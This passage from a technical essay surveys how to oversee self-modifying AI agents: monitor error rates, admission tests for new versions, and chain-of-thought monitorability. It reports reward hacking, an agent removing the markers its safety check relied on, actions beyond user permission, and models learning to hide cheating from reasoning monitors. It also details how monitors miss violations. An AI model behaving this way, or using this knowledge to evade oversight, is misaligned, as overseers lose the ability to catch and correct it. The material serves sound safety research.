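Newer models do better on Who&When. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, given the whole log at once, identifies the right step in 46.4% of logs from automatically generated teams of agents and in 22.4% of logs from a team that people designed. The paper's method raises these figures to 55.2% and 29.3%. The percentages for the human-designed team fit a set of only 58 logs, so the gain there is about four logs.

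How a model reads a trace can matter more than which model it is. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read whole traces from TRAIL. Only 29% of the places it flagged in the GAIA traces matched a labelled error, and only 7% in the SWE-bench traces. These figures rose to 82% and 86% when the same model was used in a framework that judges each step separately and adds some checks on the whole run. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed the framework, so an independent replication would be welcome.

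These percentages also don't measure how many errors the framework missed. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of flagged places that match a label, while Sanayei and colleagues use the same term for the share of labelled places that a verifier finds. A verifier that correctly flagged one of six errors in a trace, and nothing else, would score 100% by the first definition and 17% by the second. Evaluating a safety overseer requires both figures, and the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

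Madvil and colleagues found that TRAIL's annotators labeled errors inconsistently, blaming the same malformed request on the tool at some steps and on the model at others. On data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time, largely because annotators' conventions put the label there. Where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Several published methods still clearly beat the rule on other datasets, so some of the progress is real, but a builder should compare any overseer with a rule this simple before trusting its score.

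SICA's overseer reads the whole call graph at once, much like the arrangement that did worst on TRAIL, and the graph's shortened entries lack the details needed for a step-by-step check. It seems better for the overseer to judge new events in full and occasionally review the whole run. However, TRAIL mostly contains honest mistakes, so it provides little evidence about deliberate violations.

### Error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

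Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor whose job is closer to an overseer's. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than a person, reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model that works in two stages. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, a slower check with written reasoning.

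| Test set | Cases | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate probably comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. It excludes violations that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

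In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared repository.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage. Still, a builder should not assume that a person who approves requests all day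 will catch what an overseer misses.

A much worse result comes from a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's permission and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. The exact figures deserve caution because this is a second-hand summary and another Claude model judged the actions, though people verified its judgements. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Among the kinds of action the classifier does review, the miss rate was 70%.

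Auto mode's miss rate was 5.7%, 11%, 17% or 81%, depending mainly on which cases were tested. None of these figures can replace a test of SICA's overseer on the acts its builder wants to catch.

### What error rates mean in use

A small false-alarm rate adds up when an overseer checks often. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. SICA's overseer makes 120 checks an hour by default, and Robeyns and colleagues note that an improvement step can take around an hour. At that false-alarm rate, the overseer would interrupt about 70% of healthy steps of that length (1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70). To interrupt fewer than 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,300 checks.

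In practice the checks are not independent, because each one rereads much of the same trace along with the overseer's earlier notes. An overseer that misreads a harmless command at one check may well misread it again at the next. For a given false-alarm rate per check, fewer runs have a false alarm than if the checks were independent, but those that do may have several in a row. Under SICA's rules, another false alarm after a warning can lead to cancellation. Builders should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per check.

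When violations are rare, most alarms are false even if the overseer is fairly accurate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and the overseer flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- share of alarms that are real: 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Catching all ten harmful runs would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The 1% false-alarm rate is per run. If it were per check, and each run had three independent checks, only 3% of alarms would be real.

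Auto mode's slower check also reduces false alarms at the expense of missing some dangerous actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, then at the error rates for real actions, the quick check alone would catch about nine and raise 849 false alarms. Both stages together would catch about eight and raise 40. A person could review the 40 but would soon stop reading the 849 carefully. If an alarm only passes the case to a stronger model, 849 may be acceptable. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using monitors like theirs to rank runs for human review, because when failures are rare, most of the monitors' alarms would be false.

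Low base rates are also why builders have to plant violations. In the example, the overseer leaves about 9,900 runs unflagged, and only one of them is harmful. Someone checking unflagged runs at random would have to read thousands to have a good chance of finding it.

A perfect test result still leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the overseer catches all 300 violations in a test. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when m is about 0.01. Any miss rate above 1% would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. For a perfect result on n cases, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per trace, and at that price labeling 3,000 traces would cost nearly $38,000.

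The bound holds only if the cases are independent and resemble the violations the overseer will encounter. Three hundred variations on 30 basic tricks provide less information than 300 different tricks. In the worst case, they count as only 30 cases, and the bound rises to about 10%. Adding more cases of the same kinds doesn't show whether the overseer would catch a kind of trick that the test leaves out.

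### Retesting as the agent changes

A self-modifying agent can change until its behaviour no longer resembles the cases used to test its overseer. In iteration 8, SICA cut the surrounding text shown with each file edit, and in iteration 13 it cut more, both times to save tokens. An overseer tested on the fuller output would then have less evidence about each edit. In iteration 5, SICA added a tool that summarises code, so the agent could act on a summary where it had previously opened the file.

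Naagarajan and Streif show how far a monitor's performance can fall after a change that seems superficial. One of their detectors compared the agent's text with text from successful runs. With GPT-4o playing the customer, it ranked a failed run above a successful one 80% of the time. When an open model replaced GPT-4o, this fell to 55%, barely better than chance. A detector that read the agent model's internal activations stayed at about 80%, but builders who rent a commercial model usually can't use one. An overseer model may cope with such changes better than a simple text comparison, but builders would need a new test to find out.

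Repeated selection could do more damage than chance changes. Suppose ten candidate versions cheat and the overseer catches nine. Those nine score lower because their runs are cancelled, while the tenth keeps the points it gained by cheating. A loop that builds on high scorers will favour the tenth, and later versions may inherit its method. The overseer missed 10% of the cheating versions before selection, but it may miss nearly all of those that survive. Robeyns and colleagues did not test for this. The nearest observed case is version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which earned a perfect score after removing the markers its check relied on.

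What a builder should rerun depends on what has changed:

| Change | Test to run |
|---|---|
| The overseer's prompt, model or settings | Replay all stored traces |
| The way the system shortens or formats traces | Rebuild the overseer's view from the full logs, then replay |
| The agent's model, tools, prompts or sub-agents | Make new traces with the new version, with and without planted violations |
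| No known change, but a commercial model as overseer | Replay a sample on a fixed schedule |
| The discovery of a violation that the overseer missed | Add similar cases, fix the overseer, then replay everything |

If the agent can edit its overseer, as in SICA, every new version needs both the replay and the new traces. The replay is fairly cheap because it runs only the overseer, but new traces cost more. SICA's last version averaged $1.70 per problem, so 300 runs with planted violations would cost about $510. Repeating them for 15 versions would cost about $7,650, more than the whole original experiment.

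Testers can reduce the work by planting about 30 violations in each new version and running the full 300 only occasionally or before giving the agent more access. They can also use the ordinary benchmark runs to check for false alarms, if someone reviews the alarms. Thirty cases are enough to reveal a large drop in performance, though too few to establish a low miss rate. If the overseer had begun to miss one violation in five, it would have about a 0.1% chance of catching all 30.

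Retests should include cases that the overseer used to catch, because fixing one weakness can create another. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic violations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Once a builder has used a held-back case to change the overseer's prompt, that case is no longer an independent test, and the builder has to replace it.

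## Checking each new version before it replaces the old one

Even a well-tested overseer can fail to notice that a harmless-looking edit will make later runs worse. When SICA shortened its file editor's output in iteration 13, an overseer would have seen an agent working normally and saving some tokens, yet the new version scored 17 percentage points lower on SWE-bench. Part of the drop may be due to chance, and Robeyns and colleagues do not show that the edit caused it. Watching the improvement step could not have settled whether it did.

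Chen and colleagues argue that a change needs a safety check both when the system commits it and when a later run uses it. An overseer that watches every run performs the later check, but by then the change is already in use. The earlier check requires an admission test, which a modified version must pass before it replaces the old one.

Robeyns and colleagues propose something similar as their second safeguard, after observability. They say a builder could add safety tests to SICA's benchmark set, so that the loop checks each version before that version makes the next revision. They did not try this, and all the benchmarks in their runs measure capability.

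Safety tests need their own pass mark, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset a failure. If they were instead added as a fifth benchmark with the same weight as the other four, a version that passed 10 percentage points fewer of them would lose only 0.01 of utility, which it could regain by saving 40 cents or 12 seconds per problem.

SICA's loop also has no step for rejecting a new version. The published algorithm ends by returning the newest version before running it on any benchmark. Robeyns and colleagues did score the last version in their experiment, but a builder who follows the published algorithm has to add that step.

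People should also write the safety tests themselves. Robeyns and colleagues had the agent produce two of SICA's four benchmarks, and they suggest that future systems could design new ones when the old ones become too easy. This may work for measuring capability, but a safety test written by the agent could miss the behaviour its edits introduce, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

### An admission procedure

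A program outside the agent's reach should run these steps, starting with the ones that need the least computing time:

1. Freeze the candidate. Save its code, prompts, notes and settings, compute a fingerprint of them, and record which model it uses. Only this exact copy may later go into use.
2. Review the code difference. Before anything runs, a person or a separate model compares the candidate with the current version and looks for changes to permissions, logging, network access and notes that later versions will read. The reviewer also needs a list of what the other checks depend on, or an edit like the one that disabled the Darwin Gödel Machine's check will look like tidying.
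3. Replay old cases. In a sandbox, run both versions on the failures that the edit is meant to fix and on tasks that used to work.
4. Run the safety tests. These should include chances to commit forbidden acts, in situations that the agent has not seen before.
5. Admit or reject. The program applies a rule that the builder fixed in advance and logs the evidence. Rejected versions go where no agent can read them.
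6. Keep the old version restorable, together with the notes and memory that belonged to it. Restoring it once as a trial shows whether the copy is complete.

### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built and measured an admission test of this kind. Their agent has frozen weights and may change only a collection of written rules for its own behaviour, such as a rule to verify a file path before deleting anything. The Harness, a program around the agent, works in four stages:

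1. Detect: after each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. The Harness reacts if the score drops more than 0.15 below its best value so far, or if that best value is below 0.5 and has not risen by at least 0.02 for ten turns.
2. Notice: the Harness leaves the agent a notice. If a closer look at the latest turn confirms a fault, it also saves the session as a case for replay.
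3. Heal: the agent reads the notice, inspects the trace and writes a rule.
4. Validate: the Harness decides whether the rule becomes permanent.

To test a rule, the Harness replays at most three saved failures of the kind that prompted it and at most two protected cases. A protected case is a saved session together with the measures on which it scored well. Write Δ for a score in the replay minus the score recorded originally. The Harness admits the rule if

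- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failure case, and
- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case.

One violation of the second condition is enough for rejection, however large the improvement.

Tayebati and colleagues ran 16 matched pairs, with and without the Harness. The pairs covered four models and four sets of tasks, which came from AppWorld (work with everyday apps), Terminal-Bench, and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench (customer service). The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the Harness admitted 1,244. Replay decided about a third of the cases:

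| Result in replay | Rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the original failure and harmed nothing tested | 420 | Admitted |
| Improved the original failure but harmed a protected case | 211 | Rejected |
| Did not improve the original failure | 172 | Rejected |

Of the 383 rejections, 211 (55%) were of rules that had improved the failure that prompted them. These 211 were a third of the 631 rules that improved their original failure, and each also damaged something that had worked before. A loop that checked only whether an edit fixed its original problem would have kept all 211.

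The true share could be higher or lower. Two protected cases cover little, so some admitted rules probably did damage that nobody measured. The Harness also saves only sessions in which something went wrong, so its protected cases are the good parts of flawed sessions.

Chance can also make the Harness reject harmless rules. Agents vary from run to run, and the Harness compares each replay with a single earlier score. It selected the protected measures because they had scored well, so some would drop in a second run even without a new rule. For the same reason, failures would tend to look better in a second run. With five sessions and four measures, there are 20 chances for a drop of 0.05. If each drop had an independent 5% chance of happening by accident, the Harness would reject 64% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict.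 A builder can estimate how often scores drop by chance by also replaying the cases without the new rule.

When replay is impossible or stays inconclusive, the Harness uses a forward trial, which checks the next three sessions for the original failure. The trial includes no protected cases. A rule passes if the failure stops or if its rate falls by at least five percentage points from the earlier rate. If there is no history, the Harness sets the earlier rate at 100%, so a rule passes unless the failure recurs in all three sessions. On Terminal-Bench, where the Harness couldn't replay anything, it admitted all 70 rules that the agents proposed, so passing the trial gave builders little reason to trust a rule.

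Agents with the Harness completed more of their work in all 16 pairs, but the gains were small, and only two were clearly larger than chance would explain. The larger of these two experiments used GPT-5.6 Terra on 166 AppWorld tasks, where the average completion score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. These results do not show that the admission test helped, because the agents in the comparison could not modify themselves. Tayebati and colleagues designed but did not run a fairer comparison, in which the agents' rules would take effect permanently without a test.

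#### Rules that pass separately and fail together

On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna with the Harness began 0.017 ahead of the same model without it and ended 0.016 behind. Its active rules grew from an average of 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last, and each had passed its test. The rules may have contradicted one another, or their growing number may have distracted the model. Luna's decline was the clearest among five configurations the researchers tracked over time, but three of the five improved, so chance could explain it.

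The Harness has a further check for such cases. It replays all saved cases under all active rules and reports a failure if any measure falls by 0.05 or more. This check could not have caught the decline, which was small, spread over many tasks and measured mostly on tasks outside the saved collection. The equivalent precaution for SICA would be to compare about every fifth version with the original agent on a large set of new tasks.

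#### What the Harness assumes

The Harness assumes that the agent is not adversarial. Tayebati and colleagues do not defend against an agent that stores its changes somewhere else, manipulates the evaluator or writes a rule whose harm the measures do not detect. They also assume that the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the admission program, the saved cases or the record of past decisions. SICA might not meet this second assumption, because the code its agent edits includes a copy of the benchmarks.

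The measures cover how reliably the agent does tasks, so a rule that made it more willing to break a user's limits could pass. A builder could add measures of safety to the same test. Candidate rules also influence the agent while the Harness is testing them. This may be acceptable for advice about file paths, but a builder should test new code in a sandbox.

An evaluator may be wrong even if the agent cannot edit it. During development, the judge models marked the agent down for using the Harness's own tools, giving this as a reason for low scores in 14% of sampled explanations. Clearer instructions reduced this to 0.17%. The whole arrangement cost 1.72 times as much as running the agents alone. Runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waited for its scores after every turn.

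### What a score, a certificate and a proof establish

The Harness's verdict is a measurement on a handful of sessions, with no stated chance of error. Stronger evidence is possible, but it requires more assumptions:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | This version achieved this score on these tasks in this run | The scoring program worked correctly |
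| Statistical certificate | The chance of ever admitting a version that is no better, on a stated measure, is at most a chosen limit | Fresh test cases from a fixed source; a frozen candidate; an evaluator and error budget that the agent cannot change |
| Gödel machine's proof | Switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for another change | Consistent axioms that correctly describe the hardware, the code, the environment and the goal |

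A benchmark score is evidence of how well an agent will do on future work only if the benchmark has enough tasks and they resemble that work. Reusing the same tasks makes the score weaker evidence, because a loop that keeps the best scorers will favour versions that suit those particular tasks. SICA's 53% was the highest of 16 scores on the same 50 SWE-bench tasks, so luck probably contributed to it, and the score would likely be somewhat lower on new tasks.

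#### Statistical certificates

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), released in July, presents SEA, an agent that can change its scaffold around a frozen model. For each proposed edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks at the same time. It then admits the edit if

L − εW ≥ −tolerance.

L is a lower confidence bound on the average gain in reward. W measures how far the edit shifted the rewards, and ε is an assumed limit on how strongly a change to the agent alters the situations it then encounters. If the evidence is too weak, SEA keeps the old version. "Anytime-valid" means the bound holds however often the system checks the results and whenever it stops.

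Each statistical component of this test has a published proof, but the paper does not claim to have proved that the test as a whole is safe. It is an open question whether the guarantee holds when the agent proposes its own edits and each edit changes the data. The correction also depends on knowing ε. SEA's coding experiments omitted this admission test because it took too long, so the reported gains on 52 SWE-bench tasks (from 24 to 28 solved with one model, and from 29 to 34 with another) provide no evidence about it.

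*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose method SEA extends, proves a guarantee for a more restricted setting. Let U(s) be the expected score of version s on cases from a fixed source. The builder chooses a probability δ, for example 5%. If each test has a small enough chance of admitting a candidate that is no better, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every admitted change raises U.

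One test works like a series of bets. The builder starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each paired case by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the old version's and λ is a fraction fixed in advance. If the candidate is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With λ = 0.5 and pass-or-fail tasks, the stake grows by half when only the candidate solves a task and halves when only the old version does. For α = 5%, the stake has to reach 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses.

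A test that lets the builder check the results at any time can need more evidence to admit a candidate than a conventional test, which fixes the number of tasks in advance and checks the results once at the end. Suppose that, over 50 tasks, the candidate solves 10 that the old version fails and fails 2 that the old version solves. If the versions were equally able, the probability of a result at least this good would be 0.019, so the conventional test would admit the candidate at the 5% level. If the two losses came first, the stake would end at 0.5² × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, below the 20 needed to admit the candidate. But the builder could then run more tasks, which the conventional test does not allow after a disappointing result.

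These calculations require the builder to freeze the candidate before drawing the test cases. The builder may draw tasks at random from a fixed pool, even if some repeat, but the conclusion then covers only that pool. Wu and colleagues also place the evaluator, the test data and the record of past attempts in a protected layer. A certificate does not authorise changes to that layer, so the agent can't rewrite everything.

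The certificate covers only what the score U measures. If U is the share of programming tasks solved, the certificate holds even when every admitted version is less safe than the last. It also doesn't ensure that the system will find any improvements, since a test that rejected every new version would satisfy it.

#### The Gödel machine's proof requirement

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that approves rewrites. It starts with a set of axioms and a routine that searches for proofs. Before it carries out a rewrite, it must prove a statement of this form:

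u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching).

Here u is expected future utility, typically the total reward over the rest of the machine's life, after accounting for the resources that computation uses. Keeping the current program leaves open every better rewrite that the search might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal in this sense. A relaxed version replaces > with ≥, so the proof only has to show that switching is no worse than waiting.

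The axioms must describe how the hardware executes each instruction, what the initial program contains, which rewards and costs count, and how the environment may respond. They can include probabilities, so the environment doesn't have to be predictable. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, because contradictory axioms would let the machine prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

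This approach can handle changes to the approval process, which Wu and colleagues' certificates exclude. If a rewrite would weaken the proof searcher, any proof that the rewrite is worthwhile has to account for the consequences. But the machine cannot adopt an improvement without such a proof. Some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available.

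Schmidhuber gives examples where the proof should be easy. Doubling the speed of a subroutine, for instance, is worth the negligible time that the switch takes, whatever the exact utility. Changes to a language-model agent are rarely so easy to prove useful. To prove that a new prompt makes SICA better at repairing software, one would need axioms from which to derive how a model with billions of weights responds to that prompt and what repairs users will request, and nobody has such axioms. Wu and colleagues replace proof with statistics for this same reason.

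Proof is more practical for narrow properties of ordinary code, such as L3M's rule that file tools stay inside an agent's folders. A builder can prove limits on what any version may do and use tests to judge how well each version behaves within them. Even a complete proof depends on how utility is defined. If that definition left out privacy, a Gödel machine could prove that it should sell its users' data.

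### How errors add up over many versions

Wrong admissions add up over versions just as false alarms add up over an overseer's checks. Suppose the admission test wrongly admits 5% of bad candidates, and the loop submits 15 bad candidates whose results are independent. The chance that the test admits at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

One may be enough, since later versions inherit its code and notes. The chance would be lower if some of the 15 candidates were good, and higher if the loop ran longer or submitted several candidates per iteration.

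Wu and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with known right answers, where a program repeatedly adjusted a setting for numerical calculations. In one version, the program adopted any change that looked better on eight paired tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. Some of these changes had no effect, so the share of runs that became worse at some point may be smaller.

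The remedy is to limit the chance of a wrong admission over the whole run and divide that limit among the decisions. With a 5% limit and 15 decisions, each decision gets 0.33%. The chance of any wrong admission is then at most 5%, even if the errors are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the allowance can shrink with each attempt. One schedule that Wu and colleagues use gives attempt k an error level of

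αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

For δ = 5%, this gives 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.02% for the fifteenth, and the sum never exceeds 5%. Ten wins and two losses give a probability of 1.9% in the conventional test, so a candidate with that record would pass on the first attempt but fail on the second.

Rejected and interrupted attempts also count against the allowance. Otherwise an agent could keep resubmitting a bad version with trivial changes until one passed by chance, and 15 submissions of one bad version carry the same 54% risk as 15 different bad versions. The count must also persist when the program restarts, and the agent must not be able to reset it.

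Stricter levels require more test cases. For a fixed number of paired cases, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test will admit a candidate with a true gain of μ, with probability at least 1 − β, if

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

The formula gives about 2,000 cases at the first attempt and 3,500 at the fifteenth for an 80% chance of admitting a version that is 10 percentage points better. At $1.70 per problem for each of the two versions, the first test would cost about $6,900, nearly as much as SICA's entire experiment. Fewer cases may be enough, because the formula gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum, and more efficient tests exist. Still, 50 tasks per version are far too few to certify modest gains.

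A test that allows small losses can also let them add up over many versions, even if it never makes a mistake. SEA can accept an edit that is slightly worse than the version it replaces. If the tolerance were 0.02 and each of 15 versions lost that much, the agent would lose 0.30 in total without failing a test. Wu and colleagues mention this problem from earlier research on medical prediction models, where it is called bio-creep. The Harness limits it on saved cases by comparing each replay's score with the one recorded when it first saved the case. A loop like SICA's could limit it by testing each candidate against both the original agent and its immediate predecessor.

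## Why the case for monitoring depends on frozen weights

An admission test measures behaviour, so a builder can use the same test on new weights as on a new scaffold. Reading a trace is less dependable after training, because the text helps an overseer only if it is related to what the model does next, and training can weaken that relationship.

Robeyns and colleagues therefore believe that observability is a strong safeguard while the weights stay fixed. By observability they mean that people can oversee everything the agent does, with the help of SICA's web display and overseer. With fixed weights, they consider it "difficult but not impossible" for the model to hide messages in its chain of thought. If a self-improving system also updates its weights, they call observability on its own "clearly inadequate".

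They argue for these claims in a few sentences and did not test them. SICA never trained a model, and they report no search for hidden messages in its traces. They also expect more risk from weight updates because scaffold changes alone seem to reach a limit, as in the run on mathematics and science questions. That reason is about how capable an agent can become and has no bearing on how well anyone can monitor it. They even suggest that future systems fine-tune the model at each iteration to work with the tools the agent has just built, which would mean giving up frozen weights.

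Hidden messages are only one way for a trace to mislead its reader. A builder who relies on monitoring because the weights are frozen needs four premises, of which Robeyns and colleagues spell out only a part:

1. Difficult reasoning has to pass through text that people can read.
2. Nothing trains the model to keep its intentions out of that text.
3. Everything that changes between versions is code or text that a reviewer can read.
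4. Tests of the model and the overseer stay valid from one version to the next.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives a true account of the computation behind the answer. Monitorability, a weaker requirement, is how well a monitor can use what it can read to predict a specified property of the model's behaviour, such as whether its code cheats on a test. A model may leave most of its computation out of the text and still be easy to monitor if it writes "Let's hack" before it cheats. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often announce their misbehaviour like this.

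Researchers measure monitorability in several ways. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) multiply a monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) by its specificity (the share of other cases it does not flag). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.81. To know which cases are real, they mostly insert a hint into a question and check whether it changed the model's answer.

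*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer resources, in which a language model grades the text from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is there. Text can be easy to follow but leave out most of that reasoning. In one experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean wrote reasoning that scored 4.0 for legibility but 0.98 for coverage.

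The same paper works out how much a chain of thought can help even an ideal monitor. Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the property that the monitor has to predict. Let δ be the accuracy that the monitor gains by reading Z as well as X. Then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt reveals. If this information is 0.005 (using natural logarithms), reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, however good the overseer is.

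A chain of thought can be essential to a task without helping the monitor at all. If Y depends only on the output and the prompt, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole, and it can be large even if I(Y; Z | X) is zero. For example, a chain of thought might determine which sorting method a program will use without mentioning whether the program also reads the answer file.

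Real overseers do worse than the ideal monitor. They may fail to decode the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, or they may understand it and still misjudge the behaviour. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to hide messages in ordinary text. This supports the word "difficult" in SICA's claim, but a more capable model might be able to hide messages even with its weights frozen.

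### Whether difficult reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, base their case for monitoring on the Transformer, the design that nearly all leading models use. A Transformer passes each token upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because the model learned to write from human language.

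The argument applies only to reasoning that the model cannot do without writing. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable. They concede that a model might write out only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous acts take little reasoning. Copying the later version of a file in SICA's editing benchmark takes a command or two, and so does switching off a sandbox. An overseer that looks for such violations in the reasoning depends on the model writing it out when it doesn't need to.

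Xiong and colleagues found that the models they tested were less monitorable on harder tasks, with monitorability falling as logic puzzles grew larger. This seems to contradict the argument of Korbak and colleagues. The likely explanation, which Xiong and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a model facing a question beyond its ability uses the planted hint without mentioning it. If so, the result is consistent with the argument, because the hint makes the difficult reasoning unnecessary. The result is still a concern for monitoring agents, because an agent that cannot solve its task and finds an answer file is in much the same position. However, the models had only 1.5 and 4 billion weights, and a larger one might behave differently.

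Freezing the weights preserves a model's design and habits, good or bad. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) of two models, OLMo and GPT-OSS, that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. Nudges led the models to switch programming libraries, and a monitor tried to detect this influence. Detection fell from 75% to 25% over OLMo's training but stayed between 88% and 94% for GPT-OSS.

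The paper calls these results illustrative because the checkpoints were few and the samples small. Even so, a builder who froze the worst OLMo checkpoint would have an unchanging model whose reasoning revealed the influence only a quarter of the time. Builders who rent a commercial model seldom know what its earlier training rewarded, so they have to measure its monitorability before they rely on it.

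### What training does to the reasoning text

Much of the concern about weight updates goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, March 2025). It found that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read. Anwar and colleagues modelled one of their own experiments on its set-up:

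1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a programming task and two tests that its code should pass. A third test stays hidden.
2. The model earns its task reward by passing the two visible tests. It can do this with a general solution or by writing the expected answers straight into the code.
3. A monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning and decides whether the model is about to cheat.
4. In some runs, the model earns an extra reward when the monitor sees no cheating.

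The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. With the extra reward, it cheated less for about the first 400 of the 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating. A builder who stopped the experiment at step 400 would have concluded that rewarding clean reasoning worked.

In two other settings, misleading reasoning appeared without any reward from a monitor. The grader accepted any negative number as correct in a set of mathematics problems, and any statement that compiled in the Lean task. Models trained on the task reward alone learned to write what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the grader. Adding the monitor's reward made this worse. Keeping the overseer out of training is therefore not enough to prevent misleading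 reasoning, because a flawed task reward can also produce it. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often, because they used small models in settings designed to encourage this behavior, and the mathematics prompt hinted at the exploit.

Grading the text did not always reveal the problem. On the programming task, the monitor's reward reduced the monitor's accuracy, yet average coverage rose from 0.81 to 1.67. Coverage also rose on the mathematics problems, from 2.13 to 3.27. The reasoning had become fuller but more misleading, and a builder who tracked only coverage and legibility would have thought it had improved.

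*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up paper, reports results for one of the worst cases, a checkpoint selected because it cheated often and hid it well. The checkpoint cheated on 86.3% of the programming tasks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so a flagged solution was slightly less likely to be a cheat than an unflagged one.

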